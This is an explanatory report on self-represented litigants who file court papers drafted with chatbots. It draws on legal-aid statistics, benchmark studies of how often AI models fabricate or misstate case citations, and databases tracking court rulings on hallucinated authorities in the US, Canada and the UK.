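# Self-represented litigants, chatbots and fabricated legal authorities: the evidence from court records

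## Going to court without a lawyer, and what it means to trust a chatbot well

A self-represented litigant is a party who conducts a court case without a lawyer. American courts call such a party "pro se", and English courts use "litigant in person". Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone with a phone has been able to produce a finished-looking complaint, motion or appeal brief in a few minutes, and many self-represented litigants now do. The drafts usually cite authorities (past decisions, statutes or rules that support an argument), some of which do not exist. In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, from both lawyers and self-represented litigants.

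Judges mostly treat a fabricated citation as carelessness by whoever signed the filing. It is also evidence of how much people with no legal training believe a chatbot's account of the law, which is harder to observe, and of whether their belief matches how often the chatbot is right.

### Who goes to court alone

The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of serious crimes, but not to people in civil court, which handles debts, evictions, divorces and job discrimination. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) reports that in county courts, where most civil cases are debt collection, 96% of responding parties had no lawyer in cases filed in the year to June 2026, against 17% of the parties who filed. Roughly six in seven of the people without a lawyer in those courts were therefore defendants. (This includes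 defendants who never answered the suit, so the number of people actually writing court papers is smaller.) In 68% of family cases, neither side had a lawyer. The best-known national count, based on court data from 2012 and 2013, found at least one self-represented party in more than three-quarters of civil cases, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's summary in *Nat'l Center for State Courts* (2015).

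In federal court, by contrast, the self-represented litigant is often the one suing. Edlich (2024), in *Plausibly Illiberal*, counted 85,517 such civil cases in the year to September 2023, about a quarter of the total. Prisoners brought just over half of them. The rest were often discrimination claims against employers or appeals over social security benefits. The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reported that people outside prison have since been filing without a lawyer more often.

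Edlich gives cost as the main reason people represent themselves, and cites an estimate of $15,000 for the median plaintiff's lawyer in a federal civil case. In some studies litigants said they could have afforded a lawyer, so cost isn't the only reason, but for poor people it is the main one. The usual figure for the shortage of legal help comes from *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) by the Legal Services Corporation, the nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974 to fund civil legal aid. The study drew on a survey of more than 5,000 adults and found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had substantially affected them. No newer figure seems to have replaced it. In April 2026, the corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs* (2026) still presented 92% as the result of its most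 recent survey.

The 92% is a share of problems, not of court cases, and people had looked for legal help with only a quarter of those problems. Of those who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. People who do ask may not get help either, because the legal aid offices that the corporation funds turn away 49% of eligible requests. Their funding for 2026 is $540 million, and the White House has proposed ending the grants.

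In England and Wales, a 2012 act removed most private family disputes, and much housing and welfare work, from legal aid. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the "advice deserts" that followed, areas with no office offering legally aided advice. By 2025, neither side had a lawyer in 47% of private family cases, and both sides had one in only 15%, according to the government's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

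### What a citation is, and how to check one

American and English judges decide cases largely by following earlier decisions, so anyone making a claim about the law needs to cite a source the judge can look up. For example, a prisoner who wrote his own complaint, and whose case is about to be dismissed because the complaint is badly drafted, might argue that judges must read it more forgivingly than a lawyer's and cite *Haines v. Kerner*, 404 U.S. 519, 520 (1972).

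Haines and Kerner are the parties. "U.S." stands for *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions; lawyers call such a series a reporter. The decision begins on page 519 of volume 404, the supporting passage is on page 520 (the "pincite"), and the Court decided the case in 1972. Citations normally give the court's name beside the year. Murray State University's *How to Read a Legal Citation* uses the example *Hebb v. Severson*, 201 P.2d 156 (Wash. 1948), where "Wash." means the Washington Supreme Court. Citations to *United States Reports* omit the court's name because the series covers only one court.

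A prisoner who asks a judge to read his complaint leniently can cite page 520 of *Haines v. Kerner*, where the U.S. Supreme Court held a prisoner's complaint "to less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". Lower federal courts must follow that ruling. Without the citation, his request is only his opinion about how judges should behave.

Now compare *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). It has the same parts in the same order. "F.2d" is the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints federal appeals decisions, and "2d Cir." is the appeals court that covers New York. Nothing about it looks wrong. But Liu and colleagues point out that 995 F.2d 348 is the address of another case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

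A lay person can catch that error for free. *How to Find a Case with the Citation* (Dingledy, 2024), a law library guide, lists where to look up a citation such as "995 F.2d 348". Google Scholar and CourtListener are free. Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law require a subscription, though some law libraries have a Westlaw terminal for visitors. CourtListener's database has about 18 million citations, according to *Citation Lookup and Verification API* by Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener.

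After looking up a citation, the reader still has to compare the case names, open the cited page, find any quotation word for word, and read enough of the opinion to see whether the court decided what the draft claims. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson make about the same distinction in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations*: a database lookup exposes a missing case or a mismatched name, but finding a wrong page, an altered quotation or a misstated holding requires the text of the opinion. Citing a real case for something it does not say is called misrepresented authority, and it is the error that most needs legal training to spot.

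Free databases are also incomplete. Many opinions are available only on Westlaw or Lexis, and free copies often lack the official page numbers. *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), from the legal technology site LawNext, describes a reviewer's test of a checking tool built on CourtListener. Real cases with only a Westlaw number got the same "not found" message as cases the reviewer had made up. A failed search is therefore a reason to suspect a citation, but it doesn't prove the case is fake. This is less of a problem in Canada, where the free database CanLII has most court opinions from every jurisdiction.

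### How a chatbot writes a citation to nothing

A language model, the software behind a chatbot, produces text in small pieces, computing at each step which pieces are likely to come next given everything so far. Developers train it by adjusting it until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. Legal writing is full of citations, so the model learns their pattern thoroughly: two names around a "v.", a number, a reporter's abbreviation, another number, and a court and year that go together.

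Whether the model also learns particular facts depends heavily on how often they recur. *Brown v. Board of Education* and 347 U.S. 483 appear together in a vast number of documents, so the right numbers are by far the most likely to follow the name. An obscure state appeals decision appears in far fewer, so the model learns its citation less reliably. Owens and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did much better on prominent, much-cited courts than on lesser ones, as this account would predict.

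A tenant might ask a chatbot for a case holding that a landlord must give a second notice before evicting. Once the model has produced "As the court held in", it is likely to continue with a plausible pair of names, then the reporter for the tenant's state, then a volume number in the right range for the year. Each piece fits the ones before it, so the result has the same form as a real citation, but unless the chatbot has a search tool, it does not look the citation up. If no such case exists, the right answer is "none", but a request that presupposes a case makes the model more likely to cite one than to say there is none.

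The federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbours has written that the problem has "no end in sight" because it comes from the way AI programs are trained and structured. The Arizona Court of Appeals quotes the passage with approval in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* (2026). The federal court seems right about the cause, but its prediction is less certain, because Liu and colleagues measured a fivefold difference between two releases of ChatGPT's free default model, with the later release performing worse.

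Many chatbots can now search the web before answering, which helps. In May 2026, Free Law Project connected CourtListener directly to Anthropic's chatbot (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*). The program sends a query and adds the text of the documents it gets back to the model's input, so the model can copy a real citation instead of composing one. But a chatbot does not search every time, and when it does, the opinion it needs may be behind a paywall or the search may return nothing useful. The model can then compose a citation as before. Even with the right opinion in its input, the model can still describe the holding incorrectly. Search therefore probably removes more fabricated authority than misrepresented authority, and lay users are least able to catch misrepresentation. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites research in which general-purpose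 models got 58–82% of case-law questions wrong and commercial legal research tools got 17–33% wrong. Those studies tested older systems with different methods, so the gap is only a rough guide.

### What a signature promises

Litigants who rely on a chatbot remain responsible for what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies in US federal courts, anyone who files a paper, lawyer or not, certifies "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper has no improper purpose such as harassment. They also certify that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous case for changing it, a clause quoted in *Gentry v. Thompson* (2026). The inquiry must be objectively reasonable under the circumstances, the standard that the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia applied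 in *Kruglyak v. Home Depot USA Inc* (2025). A litigant who sincerely trusted a chatbot and checked nothing can therefore still have broken the rule.

Sanctions for breaking Rule 11 can range from a reprimand or a fine to dismissal of the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) confirmed that self-represented litigants can face these sanctions just as lawyers can. It also explained that a judge who raises the matter unprompted must issue an order describing the conduct and give the litigant a chance to answer before imposing a sanction.

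Besides this duty, courts have a tradition of leniency toward self-represented litigants, which *Haines* represents. Edlich describes the case of William Erickson, a Colorado prisoner who sued after officials stopped his hepatitis C treatment. The lower courts cited the lenient standard but dismissed his complaint, and the appeals court found his allegations "conclusory". In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out that judgment and repeated that judges must read self-represented complaints liberally, but it has never defined how liberally. Edlich argues that most federal appeals courts, except the Second Circuit, endorse the principle without really following it, and Arizona's state courts reject special leniency outright.

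A court's generous reading of a filing helps a litigant with good facts and poor drafting, but it does not excuse invented law. In *Prescott v. Beall* (2025), a federal judge in Maine acknowledged that AI is a "tempting tool" for someone alone in an unfamiliar court, but still held that a self-represented litigant must check papers for false citations before filing them.

### Trust, reliance, verification and calibration

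Courts judge conduct, so it helps to separate what people believe about a chatbot from what they do with its output. Williams distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, following older research on how people work with automated machinery. Here, trust means a user's belief that a chatbot's output is correct, and reliance means acting on the output, for example by filing it. Verification means checking the output against a source independent of the chatbot before using it, so asking the same chatbot whether a case is real does not count.

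Calibration is the match between how far a user trusts a tool's outputs and how often those outputs are right. Suppose two people each read 100 statements from different chatbots and believe 90 of them. One chatbot is right 90% of the time, the other 60%. Neither person can tell which statements are wrong, so the 10 that each doubts are random.

| Out of 100 statements | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 60% of the time |
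|---|---|---|
| Believed, and right | 81 | 54 |
| Believed, but wrong | 9 | 36 |
| Doubted, but right | 9 | 6 |
| Doubted, and wrong | 1 | 4 |

The first user is well calibrated and the second trusts far too much, although they behave identically. They may not be able to tell which one they are, because a fluent paragraph with a tidy citation looks the same from either tool.

Even the first user, whose 90% trust is perfectly calibrated, has good reason to verify before filing, because calibration in this sense is an average and a court paper consists of particular citations. Williams uses "appropriate reliance" for the stricter skill of accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, case by case. Measuring it takes two rates, the share of correct material the user accepts and the share of incorrect material the user catches. Both people in the table accept 90% of what is right and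 catch only 10% of what is wrong. If errors are independent, a brief with eight unchecked citations has about a 43% chance of being entirely sound with the better tool and under 2% with the worse one.

Checking a chatbot's citations can expose false ones, but not a controlling case that the chatbot left out. Finding that case means doing the research again, as Williams notes.

It also has drawbacks, so a litigant may rely on a chatbot without trusting it much. Take a tenant who must answer an eviction suit by Friday. She estimates, correctly, that the chatbot is right about 60% of the time. Legal aid has turned her away, the law library is open only while she is at work, and if she files nothing she will probably lose by default. She files the chatbot's draft despite her low trust in it because her other options look worse. She could delete the citations she has no time to check, and often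 she should. But that can also hurt her case, at least on appeal. In *Kotchka*, the Arizona court noted that an appellant can forfeit arguments that lack supporting authority.

Another tenant might file the same draft because he believes every word of it. A judge who found an invented case in either tenant's answer would know that the tenant had relied on the draft without checking it adequately, but not how much the tenant had trusted it.

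## Tests of chatbots: how often they invent or misstate legal authorities

The newest figures on how often chatbots answer legal research questions correctly come from *Legal Research Bench* (2026), an ongoing test on US law by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. On 5 November 2026, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, gave completely correct answers to 55.77% of the questions with access to search tools. Three other models scored 55.29%.

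### Complete answers, with search switched on

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 413 questions written by practising lawyers, each with a reference answer and a checklist of about nine points that a correct answer must contain. The AI model being tested can search the web and CourtListener, read opinions in full, and take up to three hours. Its answer passes only if it covers every point and every link leads to the intended authority. Another model marks the answers, and it agreed with a panel of lawyers slightly more often than the lawyers agreed with one another.

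The best of the thirteen models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions but earned 85.4% of the available marks. So a failed answer is often mostly right but lacks something essential, such as a particular statute or a controlling case, and lay readers can't easily notice the omission.

Bad sources seem to be a smaller part of the problem. In 4.3% of runs, the answer covered every point and failed only because a link was invalid or led to something else. The full share of runs with bad links is at least that high, because the figure excludes answers that were also wrong in substance, but a dead link doesn't always mean the case was invented.

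Search makes an enormous difference. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 passed on only 8.7% of questions. The area of law matters too: family law, where people often have no lawyer, came last, with an average pass rate of 14.9% across the models even with search. (Only 45 of the questions were about family law, so that average is rough.)

A litigant using a free chatbot probably gets results well below the top score. Gemini 4 Carbon took almost 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model in the October paper, had a pass rate of 12.6% with search and 2.2% without. However, Muse Spark 1.3 Max, one of the models that scored 55.29%, took about five minutes and cost 59 cents, so good results may soon become cheaper.

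Lawyers make mistakes as well. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and three legal AI products scored higher than lawyers on the same research questions in an earlier Vals AI study. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) puts the lawyers' baseline score at 69%. Vals AI cautioned that the study covered general research, not the drafting of court papers, where self-represented litigants get into trouble.

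### Invented citations in eight generations of free ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested drafting directly, using 92 prompts they derived from real court filings that contained fabricated citations. Each prompt is a request that could have produced such a filing. In one, the user requests an objection on behalf of a plaintiff after a magistrate judge recommended against letting her sue without paying the court fees. The prompt includes an instruction to cite relevant cases and the facts of her finances: no income of her own, a joint bank account that supports a family of five, and a home she can't raise money from.

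The researchers gave the same prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had at one time been the default for free users. The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name.

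About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 failed that check. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones. The median case in GPT-3.5's drafts had more than 500 citations in other documents. For GPT-4o the median was as low as 105. A less famous case may fit the litigant's facts better than a landmark does, but it takes longer to check and is more likely to be missing from the free databases. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases but also had the lowest fabrication rate, so obscurity doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

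These rates count a real case as correct even when it is cited for something it never held, so the share of citations with some error is higher. But the rates may overstate errors on the average request, because the prompts came from filings that already contained errors and may be harder. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the models that free users get today.

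### From one citation to a whole brief

One invented case anywhere in a filing is enough to get a litigant into trouble. If each citation has probability *p* of being fabricated, and the errors are independent, a brief with *n* citations has at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Fabrication rate per citation | 5 citations | 15 citations | 30 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 6% | 17% | 31% |
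| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 29% | 64% | 87% |
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Fifteen citations is a realistic number for a draft. If each of the eight models answered each of the 92 prompts once, the drafts averaged about 11 citations, and the newer models were above the average. A brief with more citations is more likely to contain a fabrication. In the table, a GPT-4o brief with 30 citations is slightly more likely to contain one than a GPT-5.1 brief with five.

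However, fabrications within a brief are probably not independent. Some areas of law are more obscure than others, so a model that invents one case on a topic is more likely to invent another on it. A model also generates each sentence based partly on its earlier output, so one false citation can lead to more. Suppose half of all briefs are on easy topics, with a fabrication rate of 1% per citation, and half are on hard ones, with a rate of 12.14%. The average is still 6.57%, but the chance that a 15-citation brief contains a fabrication drops from 64% to about 50%.

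At a fabrication rate of 6.57%, a 15-citation brief contains about one invented case on average, whether or not the errors cluster. If errors cluster, fewer litigants file a brief with invented cases, but those litigants cite more of them.

The same numbers make GPT-5.1 easy to overtrust. A user who looks up one citation will find a real case more than nine times in ten. If one of a brief's 15 citations is fabricated, someone who checks three at random will miss it four times out of five, and will probably be more confident than before.

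### Five kinds of error, from easy to hard

Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five types, partly to test automated citation checkers. Their examples come from real cases, and lawyers made several of the mistakes.

A case name that doesn't match its citation is probably the easiest error for a lay person to spot, because looking up the citation brings up a different case. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Anyone who typed that number into Westlaw would have seen the wrong name, though a lay person would first have to find a law library with a terminal.

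A non-existent case is a little harder to check. The self-represented plaintiff in *Sims v. Souily-Lefave* cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A search for it finds nothing, but a search for a real case sometimes finds nothing either, so a user who already believes the chatbot can blame the database.

To catch a false quotation, the user has to search the text of the opinion. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive*, the plaintiff quoted a line about courts' power "to police themselves" from *Chambers v. NASCO*. *Chambers* is a real Supreme Court decision about that power, but it doesn't contain the quotation. A reader who only skimmed the opinion would probably have been reassured because the subject matched.

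Wrong page numbers are hard to check because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. In the researchers' made-up example, a citation to page 514 becomes one to page 511. Such an error may do little harm to the argument, but some judges care about page references. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, the court warned a lawyer who had omitted them that it would disregard citations without them.

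Misrepresentation of a real case is the hardest error for a lay person to detect. A lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that someone suing over a defamatory statement must show the exact statement and its source. The decision contains no such rule. A lay person would have to read the opinion and distinguish what the court decided from what it merely mentioned to discover this.

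The eight-generation experiment counted only mismatched names and non-existent cases. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a rate that includes misrepresentation. Models answered legal questions in three-turn conversations and were told to cite a source for every factual claim. One question was whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, a mechanic spoke of leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. An automated judge then took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited sources and read them. A claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't support it.

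Web search lowered the share of legal claims that failed from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it did not help GPT-5.2's reasoning version, for which 33.5% of claims failed without search and 35.6% with it. The same study's results on questions about scientific papers suggest why. Search cut GPT-5.2's false references on those questions from 28.1% to 6.4%, but more than half of its claims still said something that the source did not support. This fits the expectation that search removes invented sources more readily than misdescribed ones.

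The legal percentages are approximate, because the researchers checked their automated judge against human readers only on claims about scientific papers. They also can't be compared directly with the 6.57%, which is a share of citations, not claims. Still, if close to a third of a chatbot's sourced statements about law lack support, they are a bigger problem than invented cases, and a litigant won't find them just by confirming that every case exists.

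The failure rate on the legal questions rose in later turns of a conversation. Across the tasks that required sources, between 3% and 20% of the false references in a first answer appeared again later. A litigant who revises a brief over one long chat therefore risks building on early mistakes.

The much higher error rates Williams cites come from models now several generations old. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports the same range for general chatbots. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) showed that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also made things up, although the companies had advertised otherwise.

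Chatbots seem to cite statutes more reliably than cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the authorities in models' exam answers and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false, against 14.8% of the statutes. Japan has a different legal system, but the gap makes sense because there are far fewer statutes than decisions, and people quote the same statutes repeatedly.

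### What changes when a lay person asks

These tests mostly use well-formed questions. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that the scores are therefore an upper bound on how well chatbots perform for self-represented litigants. Someone with legal training has already picked out the relevant facts in a benchmark question, dropped the rest, and made the stage of the case clear. Self-represented litigants tend to tell the story in the order it happened, bury the important fact in the middle, and leave others out, and they may start from a mistaken idea of the law. Even the prompts that Liu and colleagues rebuilt from real filings name the right document and list the facts in order.

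Lou and Shin then cite general research in which models do worse under such conditions. For example, Yang and colleagues found that when a prompt left out a necessary detail, models assumed one and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. Lou and Shin's own experiment provides weaker evidence. They added typing errors or sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, and accuracy generally fell in the three small, older OpenAI models they tested. Their harshest condition had a typing error in every second word, which few people would make, and newer models may cope better.

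A pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, provides more direct evidence that lay people leave out important details. Sixteen undergraduates read the facts of a civil case for two minutes and then, from memory, wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important to the dispute, while the other eight included 68.1% in messages of similar length. The sample is tiny, and real litigants know their own cases far better than these students knew theirs, but they may be no better at telling which details matter.

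A lawyer would ask questions to fill the gaps. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, examined whether chatbots do the same. They turned 65 court cases into first-person accounts of legal trouble, followed by requests for help, and gave them to 23 chatbots. Four lawyers, covering immigration, foreclosure and personal injury, then read ten conversations each. In all three fields, they found that chatbots failed to ask for necessary facts. A personal injury lawyer said that lawyers have to ask about neurological injuries because accident victims "just focus on broken bones", but the chatbots didn't ask about them.

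The chatbots also took the user's question as given. Asked how to stop the forced sale of a home, several current models suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer would first have wanted to know what the owner could afford and whether a delay would help. The four lawyers who judged the answers were not neutral, since chatbots compete with lawyers, and the study didn't compare the chatbots' advice with having no help at all. But their complaint that the chatbots failed to ask questions is specific, and it matches what Lou and Shin predict.

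A related problem, according to LLRX, is that a user who asks for support for a wrong legal proposition often gets it, with invented or misdescribed authorities. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured something close to this. Each test item gives a model a passage from a court opinion, with the description of a cited case's holding blanked out, and offers five possible holdings plus "none of these". In 1,670 items, the correct answer was "none of these", but the six text-generating models still chose a holding in 37.8% to 85.6% of them. This matters because a litigant whose argument has no case behind it needs to be told so. Demir ran the models with little or no reasoning, and a multiple-choice format may invite guessing, so a chatbot with time to search could do better.

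Lay users get one warning, the suggestion to see a lawyer. Escher and colleagues found that 81.0% of answers included this suggestion or a referral to legal aid, but the typical model's rate fell by about 13 percentage points between the first answer and the second. One current OpenAI model included it in only 38.8% of answers. The warning is also little indication of whether a particular answer is right.

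Disagreement between a chatbot's repeated answers can be a sign of error. Frermann and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, had models summarise the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney relevant to situations that people had described on Reddit when asking for legal advice. Error rates differed between the cities, and were much lower where a model kept giving the same answer when asked several times. A litigant could ask the same question in several new chats and treat any disagreement as a reason to distrust all of the answers. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

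## Databases of rulings: how many cases are known and how many are missed

Tests measure how often chatbots get the law wrong, but not how many of those mistakes reach a judge. The best-known evidence on that is a database of court rulings that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put its total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

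The total is a count of rulings, and a false citation leads to a ruling only if somebody notices it and a judge then writes about it. It therefore doesn't measure how common false citations are, although people often quote it as if it did.

### What counts as a case

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a ruling if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that a party relied on material an AI tool made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He also includes some rulings that never confirm the use of AI, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". According to Robert, Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States because court information is easier to get there.

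Each row records the court, the date, the kind of party, the AI tool, the errors, the outcome and any monetary penalty. For example, the row for *Riverchase v. Goldwyn*, a Kansas appeal from January 2026, lists a self-represented litigant, three invented cases, two misrepresented cases, one case that a court had since overturned, and a warning.

Like most rows, that one has "Implied" in the column for the AI tool. Of the 50 newest rulings in an early-2026 copy of Charlotin's table, 28 involve self-represented litigants. Two of those 28 rows name ChatGPT, two have "Unidentified", and 24 have "Implied". "Implied" seems to mean that the court suspected AI from the errors or style of the filing. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal from May 2023, the judges wrote only that Nash might have had help, perhaps from "an artificial intelligence program such as Chat GPT".

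That suspicion of AI use is usually sound when the case is invented, because Liu and colleagues describe such citations as "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. It is weaker when the only error is a misquotation or a wrong number. Their automated checker found more than ten citation typos in appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, including a volume number of 216 where the writer meant 276.

Some entries fit the definition only loosely. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned the plaintiff without establishing that his brief contained anything false, and Charlotin's citation checker then found at least two fabrications. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer had copied a non-existent case from Bloomberg Law, and the judge treated it as an innocent mistake. The database also has a few coding errors. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reviewed 117 US entries listed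 under lawyers and found two that actually involved self-represented litigants and one duplicate.

These problems probably don't change the totals much. A bigger problem for studying trust is that each entry records reliance but rarely what the litigant believed.

Judges and opponents are probably also overlooking a lot of misrepresentation of real sources. In tests, chatbots seem to misdescribe real sources more often than they invent them. In the database, however, invented citations were the most common type of error among the first 719 entries, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). Demir reports that, by October 2026, 933 of 2,203 entries (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the argument.

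### Growth, and a possible decline

The database had 129 cases in mid-2025, according to *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* by the law firm MBHB. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives a total of 712 by the end of December, with about 90% of the rulings from that year. Vaquill, a legal data company, recorded the total again in October 2026.

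| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | | Bloomberg Law |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 | Robert |

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The counts have since fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

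Delays in adding cases could explain part of the decline. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Only 712 of those were in the database at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin added about a quarter of them later. If he is still missing a similar share of last summer's rulings, most of the drop between the first and third quarters could disappear.

But delay doesn't explain why Charlotin is adding cases more slowly overall. Either courts are writing fewer of these rulings or he is finding a smaller share of them, and both are plausible. Newer models may well invent fewer cases, and judges may write about false citations less as the novelty wears off. Charlotin may also be missing more rulings, since he told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

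The earlier growth is just as hard to interpret. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. Lawyers are unlikely to have filed fifteen times as many invented cases in 2025 as in 2024. Judges and opponents had probably learned to look for them. Charlotin also had to search retrospectively for rulings from before April 2025, and may have missed more of them than of later ones.

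Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial research services, provide a partial check on Charlotin's US figures. Both now put a warning above any ruling that discusses citations an AI tool probably invented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 889 rulings with the warning on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw on 5 June 2026. Charlotin had listed 1,058 US cases at the start of that month.

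The number of rulings missing from all three lists could be estimated by comparing the lists case by case, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate would probably be too low, because the lists are likely to share the prominent rulings and all miss the obscure ones. It would also leave out false citations that no ruling mentions.

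### The self-represented share in three countries

Self-represented litigants account for about 60% of the US cases, and that share has hardly changed in a year. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn found 160 cases with self-represented litigants, about 58% of the total, and 114 with lawyers or paralegals. UNC Law Library gives about 60% for June 2026, and Vaquill counted 885 of 1,492 cases, or 59%, for October 2026.

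Liu and colleagues write that the self-represented share has risen every year. These figures show little sign of a rise, though cumulative totals change slowly. Among the cases that Charlotin added between October 2025 and October 2026, the share was about 61%. Shares for 2023 and 2024 mean little because those two years together had only 18 US entries involving lawyers, and a few more or fewer would change the result a lot.

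Macintosh Zheng (2026) made a separate count for Canada in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searching public decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 for phrases that judges use when they cannot find a cited case. He found 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals: 7 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 87 of them (78.4%), a self-represented litigant had filed the false citations. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 decisions and left the cause open in the other 29.

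The decisions contain at least 211 fictitious citations, but 54 of the decisions mention fictitious cases without identifying the citations. The 211 therefore seem to come from the other 57 decisions, an average of about 3.7 each. If the 54 decisions involved as many on average, the total would be about 410.

Courts have a good reason to leave the names of fabricated cases out of their rulings. In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case of this kind, attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis loaded the invented opinion into their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited, and took several days to remove it. During that time, someone checking the citation on Westlaw could have found the fake case.

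Litigants in Canada can look up most opinions for free on CanLII, yet 87 of these decisions involve self-represented Canadians who filed non-existent cases. Macintosh Zheng argues that people without legal training have no reason to suspect a confident, well-formatted list of cases. He is building a citation checker, so he has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. If it's right, free access won't help people who never think to look. A count of rulings can't confirm it, though, because the count leaves out litigants who checked and deleted the false cases. Free access probably also helps opponents and judges catch false citations, which would raise the Canadian count.

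The British figures come from a barrister's collection of reported incidents. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had 100 entries on 28 October 2026, up from the two or three Lee knew of in February 2025. He classes 64% of the entries as involving litigants in person, 18% as involving lawyers or law firms, and 18% as mixed, unclear or other. He includes suspected and disputed incidents, and counts unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves as litigants in person.

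Employment tribunals account for 24% of Lee's entries and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes such as tax and immigration appeals, for another 21%. The Family Court accounts for only 3%, even though many people there have no lawyer. This low share more likely reflects unreported false citations than fewer citations by family litigants, because family judges sit mostly in private and publish few of their rulings.

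### Seven times as likely to appear, or less

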